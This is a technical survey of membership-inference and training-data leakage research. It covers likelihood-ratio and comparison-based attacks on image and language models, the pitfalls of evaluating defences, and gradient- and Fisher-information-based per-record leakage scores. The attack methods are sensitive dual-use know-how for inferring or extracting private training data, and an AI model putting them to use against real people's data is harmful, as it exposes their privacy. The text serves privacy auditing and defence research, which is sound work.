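Nobody can calculate the probability of a particular set of parameters for a neural network. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore replaced the parameters with one number, the model's loss on the record. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them see the record.
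2. The attacker computes each reference model's confidence in the correct answer for the record and rescales it so that the values are roughly normally distributed.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that saw the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

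Separate distributions for each record matter because some records are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues tested a simpler attack, which calls a record a member if its loss is low, on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, because low loss mostly identified easy pictures. High loss was much more informative, since all of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members.

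At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA with 256 reference models identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10, while the simpler attack identified practically none. This difference was hard to see in their average accuracies, which were 63.8% and 59.4%. On Wikipedia text, LiRA's average accuracy was higher than on CIFAR-10, at 65.6%, but it identified only 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate.

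LiRA's ratio is more reliable for ranking records than for estimating the number of bits. Suppose the average loss with the record is five standard deviations from the average loss without it, and the target model's loss exactly matches the first average. The log-ratio is then 18 bits. If the true spread of the losses without the record is 10% larger than estimated, the log-ratio is only 15 bits. Both figures depend on the shape of a normal curve so far from its centre that none of 128 reference models' losses would be likely to fall there.

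### RMIA

Estimating two distributions for every record requires a lot of reference models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, developed an alternative called RMIA, which also uses comparison records from the same population. For each comparison record z, it considers whether the target model is more probable if x was in the training data or if z was there instead. By Bayes' rule,

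p(θ | x) / p(θ | z) = [ p(x | θ) / p(x) ] / [ p(z | θ) / p(z) ]

The logarithm of this ratio is PMI(x; θ) − PMI(z; θ). The marginal probability of the parameters cancels, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. In practice, p(x | θ) is the probability that the target model gives to the record, and p(x) is the average probability that the reference models give to it. This only approximates the PMI for ordinary networks.

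In the full version of the attack, half of the reference models have trained on x, which puts the PMI estimate on a different scale from conditional PMI. For example, a trained model that produces one of the previous section's planted eight-digit numbers one time in six holds 23.8 bits about it compared with models that never saw it. The average probability over both kinds of reference model is already about one in twelve, so measured against that average, the model holds only 1 bit. One bit is the limit here, as it is for a membership score that starts from even odds. A version that takes less compute uses only reference models that haven't seen x and scales up their average to make up for the missing half.

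RMIA's final score is the share of comparison records for which the ratio exceeds a threshold γ. When γ is 1, an attacker who calls a record a member only if its PMI estimate is higher than those of 99% of the population has an expected false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison records therefore help the attacker choose a threshold. For a fixed model and a fixed set of comparison records, raising PMI(x; θ) never lowers the score, so the comparison records can give two records with different PMI estimates the same score but can't reverse their order.

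RMIA's main advantage is that it works with few reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured overall success by the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 and LiRA had 0.53. With 254 reference models, both had an AUC of 0.72.

### InfoRMIA

RMIA's ties become a problem at low false-positive rates. With 100 comparison records, the score can take only 101 values, and if too many non-members share the highest one, no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still catches any members. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaces the count with an average of the log-ratio over the comparison records:

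score(x) = log( p(x | θ) / p(x) ) + D_KL( p(z) ‖ p(z | θ) )

The first term estimates PMI(x; θ). The second is the KL divergence between the reference models' probabilities for the comparison records and the target model's, with each set scaled to sum to 1. This term does not depend on x, so for a fixed model and comparison set, it adds the same amount to every record's score, and the PMI estimate alone determines the ranking.

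Consistent with this, the experimental results on AG News, a collection of news articles, were the same to every printed digit with 100 comparison records as with 1,000. The KL term still matters when comparing scores from different models or interpreting them as bits, because it is never negative and can give a positive score to a record whose PMI is zero.

With four reference models on AG News, InfoRMIA identified 12.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RMIA identified none with 100 comparison records and 1.6% with 1,000. The AUCs were much closer, at 0.878 for InfoRMIA and, for RMIA, 0.857 with 100 records and 0.877 with 1,000. This would fit an improvement that came mostly from breaking ties among the highest-scoring records, because those ties hardly affect the AUC.

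### Which words a score comes from

A sequence can get a high score without revealing anything private. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* tests this by scoring each token separately, with the rest of the vocabulary as its comparison set. The KL term then depends on the preceding text, so it varies by position. A token can therefore score highly because the model's whole prediction at that position has changed, even if the token's own PMI is modest.

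One experiment used synthetic documents with marked personal details such as email addresses and passport numbers. Two of the ten highest-scoring sequences contained no private tokens. One was part of a French business plan for an online shop, and the other was a memo about teamwork software for a children's clinic. Private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens.

In the news articles, by contrast, names of people had an average score of 0.156, compared with 0.095 for words that weren't names, dates or similar items, and they were more than twice as likely to be among the top 1% of tokens. Whether private details stand out therefore depends on the data. In a long document, averaging over hundreds of ordinary words can also hide the score of one telephone number. An auditor who knows which tokens are sensitive should score those directly.

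### Attacks on larger language models

Most of these results come from small models or models trained on the same data many times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether strong attacks also work on language models trained more typically. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. In the main experiment, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, and LiRA used 128 reference models.

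LiRA did better than chance at every model size, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. On the largest model, its AUC was 0.553. Morris and colleagues' law relating capacity to membership inference predicts almost no success at 20 tokens per parameter for an attack that uses only the loss, so LiRA's reference models do help.

Repeated passes over the training data made the attack much more effective. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. When the same kind of model trained on only 524,000 documents, the attack became almost perfect after 13 passes. Among models trained on the same amount of data, larger ones were easier to attack.

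In typical training, even the strongest results give little certainty about individual documents. Among the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores for Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of the documents tested were members, so being in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5, which is 1.3 bits of evidence. The 713 are only about one in 10,000 of the model's seven million training documents.

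None of these members was practical to extract. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the next 50. Recognising a document takes far fewer bits than reproducing it, as with random strings.

The attack's classifications were also unstable. When Hayes and colleagues repeated it on many target models trained on different random halves of the data, it classified a typical member as a member 54% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across target models. Some instability is inevitable when models hold little information about a record. Even the outlier in the ten-number example had a negative conditional PMI in 22% of posterior draws, and in those cases the best possible test would favour the wrong answer. Documents were easier to identify if they were longer, contained unusual words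 or appeared late in training.

### The dispute between LiRA and RMIA

Hayes and colleagues chose LiRA because it outperformed RMIA when they had many reference models. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, co-written by one of RMIA's inventors, argues that their implementation of RMIA differs from the published method. It also says that the difference between the two attacks is within the margin of error with many reference models, and that RMIA is better with few.

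The AUCs from the two groups don't differ much in what they imply:

| Target model | Reference models | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, tested by RMIA's inventors | 4 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| Image classifier, tested by RMIA's inventors | 254 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Language model, tested by Hayes and colleagues | 4 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| Language model, tested by Hayes and colleagues | 64 | 0.678 | 0.658 |

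With four reference models, RMIA was the better attack in both sets of experiments. The disagreement is about a gap of 0.02 on language models when many reference models are used, and both attacks would score below 0.7 whichever result is right.

A more serious concern is that both attacks may use too little of the information in the model. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve, but LiRA reduces a whole document to its average loss. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loss of every token and models how the losses vary together.

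Suppose the losses on two tokens rise and fall together by the same amount from one training run to the next, and training on the document slightly lowers only the first. Adding the losses mixes this small change with the random variation in both, while subtracting one from the other cancels the variation and leaves only the change.

With this adaptation, LiRA identified up to 87.5 times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, in a setting where the ordinary version barely beat chance. The experiments on text used a small network trained from scratch and a language model that Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned, so they don't show how much the AUCs of Hayes and colleagues would rise. But those AUCs shouldn't be taken as an upper limit, because the experiments show that a document's loss can leave out a good deal of membership information.

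For publicly released models, attackers usually have no suitable reference models. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* tested its token-based attack on the Pythia models using text from seven sources. The only reference was a small Pythia model after a single training step, when it had learned almost nothing about language. On the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack identified 15.5% of members from GitHub at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the other six sources, the average was 0.8%, slightly worse than guessing. These low rates may reflect the poor reference as much as a lack of memorisation.

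### What an attack can prove

A successful attack in a controlled experiment establishes a minimum amount of leakage. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed on the same model. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an early attack based on the loss alone would have suggested that the classifier leaked nothing, but LiRA later identified one member in twelve. Only a proof that covers every possible attack, such as a differential privacy guarantee, can establish a maximum amount of leakage.

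Averaging an attack's accuracy over all records can make a model look safe even when the attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate helps with this comparison, but it is still an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes whether one person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 people, no attack can raise the true-positive rate above the false-positive rate by more than 1 in 50,000,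 so the defence would pass almost any evaluation even though the person it exposes has no privacy.

Aerni and colleagues propose measuring both rates for the most vulnerable records, over repeated training runs. They re-examined five published defences this way, adapting the attacks to each one, and found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had. They also tested DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise at every step. Although they used too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee, DP-SGD still protected the vulnerable records better than any of the five defences at similar accuracy.

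An attack's success can also be misleading when members and non-members differ in ways other than membership. Several researchers have reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models using documents from before the training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attack can do well on such a test by recognising newer text, even if the model memorised nothing. A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source, preferably chosen at random before training. Outsiders rarely have such a sample for a commercial model, so they can't tell how often an attack would wrongly identify a document as training data.

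Measuring the risk to one person takes many training runs, even for the developer, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would expect only one false alarm in a thousand runs without the record. Aerni and colleagues reduce the number of runs by planting many artificial records that resemble the most vulnerable ones and testing them all together, but this still requires retraining. For models too expensive to retrain even once, the main alternative is to rank records by the gradients they produce during the original training run.

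## Estimates from gradients in a single training run

Most developers train a large model only once. At each step, the training program calculates gradients for a batch of records. A record's gradient is a vector that gives the rate at which the error on that record changes with each parameter. The program averages the gradients in the batch and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. A record whose gradient points in an unusual direction probably leaves more of a trace in the model, and several researchers have turned this idea into a score for each record. They first had to deal with the fact that the parameters from a single ordinary run usually carry infinite information.

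### Why the information is infinite

If a program releases the exact average of ten real-valued measurements, someone who has nine of them can recover the tenth exactly, as with the posterior mean in the Bayesian example. A real number known to unlimited precision contains an infinite amount of information. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the output of any continuous function also gives infinite information about the input when both are continuous random variables. The proof divides a range of outputs into n equally probable intervals. Knowing which interval the output is in narrows the input down to one of n matching regions. This gives information in proportion to log n, which grows without limit as n increases.

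Comparing the run with one that leaves out a record doesn't help. If the random seed is fixed, each dataset produces a single set of parameters. If removing the record changes them at all, the actual parameters have probability zero without the record, and the ratio inside conditional PMI is infinite. A record that changed one parameter in the twelfth decimal place then gets the same score as one the model copied in full.

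Real computers have limited precision, which makes the information finite but hardly more useful. *GILBO* (2018) calculates that storing a number between −1 and 1 in the common 32-bit format preserves 26 bits of information about it. This figure depends on the number format, not on anything a model has learned. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar result for the layers inside many deterministic networks. The information a layer carries about the network's input is infinite if the input is continuous, and is the same for almost all parameter values if the input is discrete.

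### Adding imaginary noise

Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the parameters w from training on all the data with the parameters w₋ᵢ from training without record i. Their hypothetical Gaussian noise, with covariance Σ, turns these two exact points into overlapping clouds. The KL divergence between the clouds is

½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ) nats

If nine of the ten numbers in the earlier averaging example average zero and the tenth is 5, the tenth moves the average by 0.5. Its score is 18 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 72 bits when the noise is half as large. If the tenth number is 1 instead, the scores are 0.7 and 2.9 bits. The 5 scores 25 times as high as the 1 at either noise level, so the ranking is meaningful here even though the number of bits is not. With many parameters, changing the noise can also change the ranking, because the noise may be larger in some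 directions than in others.

One less arbitrary choice of Σ comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. SGD picks the records for each step at random, so the parameters keep fluctuating around the best solution. If Σ is the covariance of these fluctuations, the score equals the information that SGD would reveal in the leave-one-out comparison, provided that removing a record shifts the distribution of the parameters without changing its shape.

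The other option is to compare predictions instead of parameters. Harutyunyan and colleagues add the noise to the network's outputs, which gives

average over new inputs x of ‖f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)‖² / (2σ²)

where f and f₋ᵢ are the networks trained with and without the record. This ignores changes to parameters that don't affect any output. In the experiments they set σ to 1, so these scores are only useful for comparing records.

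Both versions still require w₋ᵢ, and they are meant to avoid retraining once for every record. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore replace the network with a linear approximation, in which each output is its starting value plus its starting gradient times the change in the parameters. With squared error as the loss, an explicit formula gives the result of any number of training steps on this approximation. The formula uses a matrix of inner products between the training examples' gradients. Removing a record deletes its rows and columns from the matrix, and standard methods update the solution with little computation. All the gradients come from the start of training, so the calculation doesn't require training the network.

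They checked the approximation by retraining networks without each of 1,000 images in turn and measuring how much the predictions changed. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.99 for a wide network with one hidden layer, and 0.88 and 0.90 for two large networks already trained on other images. For a small convolutional network trained from scratch, it was only 0.03. Influence functions, an older approximation based on the curvature of the loss at the end of training, reached 0.65 on that network. The linear approximation works only if the parameters stay close to where they started, which is a reasonable assumption for fine-tuning but a poor one for training a small network from scratch.

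Typical images got low scores in these experiments, and atypical images, mislabeled images and images from rare groups got higher ones. For example, in a class of "pets" with 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher on average. But a record's score in one training run only weakly predicts its score in another. When Harutyunyan and colleagues changed only the random starting values of the last layer, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.36.

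### Fisher information loss

Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, rely on real noise, which the developer adds to the parameters before releasing them. They measure how sensitive the distribution of released parameters is to small changes in a record z. The Fisher information is the matrix

I(z) = − average over θ of the second derivatives of log p(θ | z, rest) with respect to z

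and the Fisher information loss η is the square root of its largest eigenvalue. If the developer adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter, this becomes

η = ‖J‖ / σ

Here J contains the derivatives of the trained parameters with respect to the record's features, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can scale a small change in those features. For linear and logistic regression, J can be computed from the record's gradient and the curvature of the total loss, which requires only one trained model.

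The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely an attacker can reconstruct a feature. If the attacker's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true value is, its standard deviation is at least 1/η. In the example with ten numbers, changing a record by 1 changes the average by 0.1, so noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives η = 1. An attacker who has the other nine numbers can multiply the noisy average by ten and subtract their sum. This also multiplies the noise by ten, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the smallest the bound allows.

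In this example η is the same for a record of 5 as for a record of 1, although their smoothed scores differed by a factor of 25. Fisher information loss measures how precisely someone could estimate a record's value, and a large value can be as hard to estimate as a small one.

It also needs no prior over datasets, because it compares z only with values close to it. But converting η into bits does require a prior. With η = 1, the release is as informative as a copy of the record with noise of standard deviation 1 added. An observer who expected the record to come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 learns 0.5 bits on average. If the expected standard deviation was 10, the observer learns 3.3 bits on average.

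The limit on reconstruction also assumes that the attacker's estimates are unbiased, but real attackers often know something about the data and can use biased ones. If the records have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who halves the unbiased estimate cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.5. Hannun and colleagues write that Fisher information loss, unlike differential privacy, does not degrade when records are correlated, but this is true only for unbiased attackers. If all ten numbers are copies of one number and the attacker knows this, the released average reveals that number with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1, a tenth of the limit for a single record. The limit doesn't cover this attacker because the same estimate would be biased for datasets with ten different numbers.

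In experiments on images, the records with the highest η looked unusual. Images with a low η always had a low loss, but a high η occurred at every level of loss, so an auditor who ranked images by loss would miss some of the exposed ones. Hannun and colleagues also used η to equalize the leakage across records. They retrained the model repeatedly, each time giving less weight to records with a high η, until every record had the same η. On photographs of planes and cars, this reduced the accuracy of logistic regression only from 79.9% to 79.1%. In another test, an attacker tried to infer a patient's gene variant from a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. Before the reweighting, the attack worked much better on patients with a high η, and after ten rounds it worked about equally well on everyone.

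*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to neural networks trained with noise at every step. The Fisher information at each step depends on how the record's gradient would change if the record changed slightly. Adding up this information over the steps of one run estimates an upper limit on the total, and averaging over several runs makes the estimate more accurate.

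They tested the measure by attacking a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, trained with so little noise that its formal guarantee (ε = 2.5 million, in a variant of DP) was meaningless. The attack reconstructed the images with the highest Fisher information almost perfectly and failed on those with the lowest. For some of the hard images, its error was below the minimum that Fisher information implies for an unbiased attacker, probably because the attack's estimates were biased. With more noise, the DP guarantee still did not rule out nearly perfect reconstruction, while the Fisher information of every image implied that an unbiased attacker would do no better than guessing. But Fisher information depends on the actual data, so publishing it could leak information about the records.

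The calculation needs second derivatives, which are expensive for large networks. It also requires data that can change by small amounts, and words can't.

### Gradient uniqueness

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, a paper they revised in 2026, propose a score that works on text and needs no added noise. For a record with gradient g at some training step, the gradient uniqueness is

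G = gᵀ S⁻¹ g, where S = (sum of gₖgₖᵀ over the other records) + λI

The matrix S describes the directions of the other records' gradients, and λ is a small positive constant that makes S invertible. Suppose a model has two parameters, nine other records all have the gradient (1, 0), and λ is 0.01. A tenth record with the same gradient scores 1/9.01, or 0.11. If its gradient is (0, 1), it scores 1/0.01, or 100, because no other record's gradient has a component in that direction.

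To connect the score with information, they suppose that each record in a large collection enters the training set independently with probability p. They then ask how much the final parameters reveal about whether record j was included. As with Steinke and Zakynthinou's coin tosses, the answer can't exceed 1 bit.

The final parameters depend only on the parameters one step earlier and the last batch's average gradient. They therefore can't reveal more about membership than those two do together. By the chain rule for information, what the two reveal together is what the earlier parameters reveal plus what the gradient adds for someone who already has those parameters. Repeating this argument back to the start, where the parameters don't depend on the data, gives

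I(membership; final parameters) ≤ sum over steps of I(membership; batch gradient | current parameters)

This inequality is exact. The next part of the proof writes each term of the sum as a difference of entropies:

H(gradient) − (1 − p) H(gradient if j is out) − p H(gradient if j is in)

Abdelghafar and colleagues replace each of the three entropies with that of a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, after adding a constant to the diagonal. When batches are much smaller than the training set, and λ is scaled to match that constant, their result simplifies to

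½ [ log₂(1 + G) − p log₂(1 + G/p) ] bits per step

This always rises with G, so a higher score at any step raises the bound. But G is not measured in bits, and its total over a run does not determine the bound. With p = ½, a total of 100 gives a bound of 1.4 bits if it all comes from one step, 10.4 bits if it comes from a hundred steps of 1, and 3.0 bits if it comes from a thousand steps of 0.1. All three exceed 1 bit, the most that membership can contain, so none of them rules anything out.

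### Whether the bound is an upper bound

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. Using it for the first entropy can therefore only raise the result, which keeps an upper bound valid. The other two entropies are subtracted, so overestimating them lowers the result, possibly below the true amount of information. The proof establishes that the formula is an upper bound only when the gradients are Gaussian in all three cases.

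A small example shows how far off the Gaussian calculation can be. Suppose a model has one parameter and training takes a single step from a known starting point. Record j has a gradient of 0.01, and a thousand other records each have a gradient of exactly 1. Each record enters the training set with probability ½, and each training record enters the batch with probability ½. If the batch's gradients add up to a number ending in .01, record j must have been in the training set. On average, the step reveals 0.31 bits about j's membership. The Gaussian calculation gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit, because a gradient of 0.01 barely affects the variance of the total.

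Real gradients are less regular than those in the example, and Abdelghafar and colleagues cite evidence that they look roughly Gaussian. But the problem is general. With a finite collection of records and fixed parameters, the batch gradient can take only finitely many values, so its entropy as a continuous variable is minus infinity. Harutyunyan and colleagues added imaginary noise because of the same problem. Assuming a Gaussian distribution also makes the answer finite, but the result doesn't show how much an observer with the exact parameters could learn.

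### Calculating the score during training

For a model with P parameters, S is a P-by-P matrix. For the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, S would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Abdelghafar and colleagues avoid constructing it in three steps:

1. They use only the records in the current batch to represent the whole collection.
2. They form the matrix K of inner products between the gradients in the batch, which has only B rows and columns for a batch of B records. If h is the record's diagonal entry in K(K + λI)⁻¹, then its score is exactly h / (1 − h).
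3. They calculate K layer by layer from numbers that ordinary training already produces, without storing any record's full gradient.

On GPT-2, with batches of 16 texts, the new method raised the time per training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds, a reported factor of 1.12. On a network small enough for the direct method, the two methods' scores differed by at most 2 parts in 10 billion. The direct method took 5.47 seconds per batch and the new one took 0.04.

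The second and third steps are exact, but the first can change the scores a good deal. If a text appears ten times in a collection of a million, two copies will hardly ever be in the same batch of 16, so the calculation treats each copy's gradient as unusual, at least until the model has learned the text and the gradient shrinks. Halving λ can also nearly double the score. With 16 gradients in 124 million dimensions, nearly every gradient has a part that no combination of the other 15 can reproduce, and that part contributes its squared length divided by λ.

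### Tests on extraction

Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 sentences. Half were common knowledge, such as the freezing point of water, and half were surprising falsehoods, such as the claim that Mount Everest is a crashed alien spacecraft. The falsehoods tended to have higher gradient uniqueness. The team then gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences and counted how many it completed exactly.

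| How they chose the sentences | Recovered from top 20 | Recovered from top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient uniqueness | 20 | 35 |
| Highest counterfactual memorisation | 7 | 19 |
| At random, two draws of 20 | 5 and 9 | – |

Recovering all of the top 20 is impressive for a score that takes so little compute. The comparison with counterfactual memorisation, the average effect on performance of training with a record rather than without it, is less informative. Counterfactual memorisation recovered 7 of the 20, no better than the random draws, so it may have been a poor baseline in this experiment.

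The test also doesn't separate how surprising a sentence is from how easily an attacker can extract it. The top 20 sentences were all false, and among the 40 sentences drawn at random, the model completed 11 false ones but only 3 true ones. About 20 of those 40 would have been false, so an attacker who picked 20 false sentences at random could expect to recover about 11. Gradient uniqueness did much better than that, but ranking only the false sentences would show more clearly what it adds. The ranking also used each sentence's highest score at any step, whereas the mathematical argument concerns the sum over all steps.

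Another test used a version of GPT-2 trained for 100 passes over a collection of news articles. Abdelghafar and colleagues added up each article's scores at 11 saved stages of training and grouped the articles by total score. They then prompted the finished model with the first 45 tokens of each article. The model generally reproduced a larger share of the articles in higher-scoring groups, but it reproduced only 70% of those in the highest group, compared with nearly 90% in the next highest.

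They attribute the drop to the attack, since a weak attack may fail to use information in the model. That may be right, but if they count successful extractions as evidence for the score and blame failed ones on the attack, no test result can count against the score. The drop could also occur because the model never fully learned some of the articles in the highest group. Once a model predicts an article almost perfectly, the article's gradient is close to zero, so a score that stays high late in training may indicate text that the model still gets wrong.

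The scores in this test were also far too large for the bound to be informative. The lowest average score among the 20 plotted articles was 543. If p is ½, a single step with that score gives a limit of 2.0 bits, twice the 1 bit that membership can contain.

### Tests on membership inference

The theory behind the measure concerns membership, so extraction tests it only indirectly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) tests a closely related score against membership inference. That score is also g multiplied by an inverse matrix and by g again, but the matrix is the curvature of the loss on the other records, and the gradients come only from the last layer of the finished model.

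For linear regression, they calculated how much removing a record would increase the squared error on it. With n records and p features, the expected increase is approximately

2 × (the record's error under the true model)² × leverage / (n − p)

Leverage measures how far the record's features are from those of typical records. A record is therefore most exposed if it is both unusual and hard to predict, and its exposure falls as the dataset grows.

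To identify the most vulnerable records, Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 reference models for each task and ran LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. They then counted how many of the most vulnerable 1% of records were among the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing records at random would find 5% of them.

| Task and model | Loss | Gradient length | Curvature-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.8% |
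| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| Film reviews, fully fine-tuned BERT | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The curvature-based score beat gradient length in every row, which supports the idea that a gradient's direction relative to the other gradients matters. On the film reviews, the only text in these tests, it was no real improvement on the loss. It also missed well over half of the most vulnerable records in the CIFAR-100 test, so it can help in choosing which records to examine first but can't show that the rest are safe.

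Scoring the records was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the reference models. Dorseuil and colleagues also calculated an influence score from the gradients of the whole network in two tasks. In both, this score was slower to calculate and found fewer of the vulnerable records than the score from the last layer alone.
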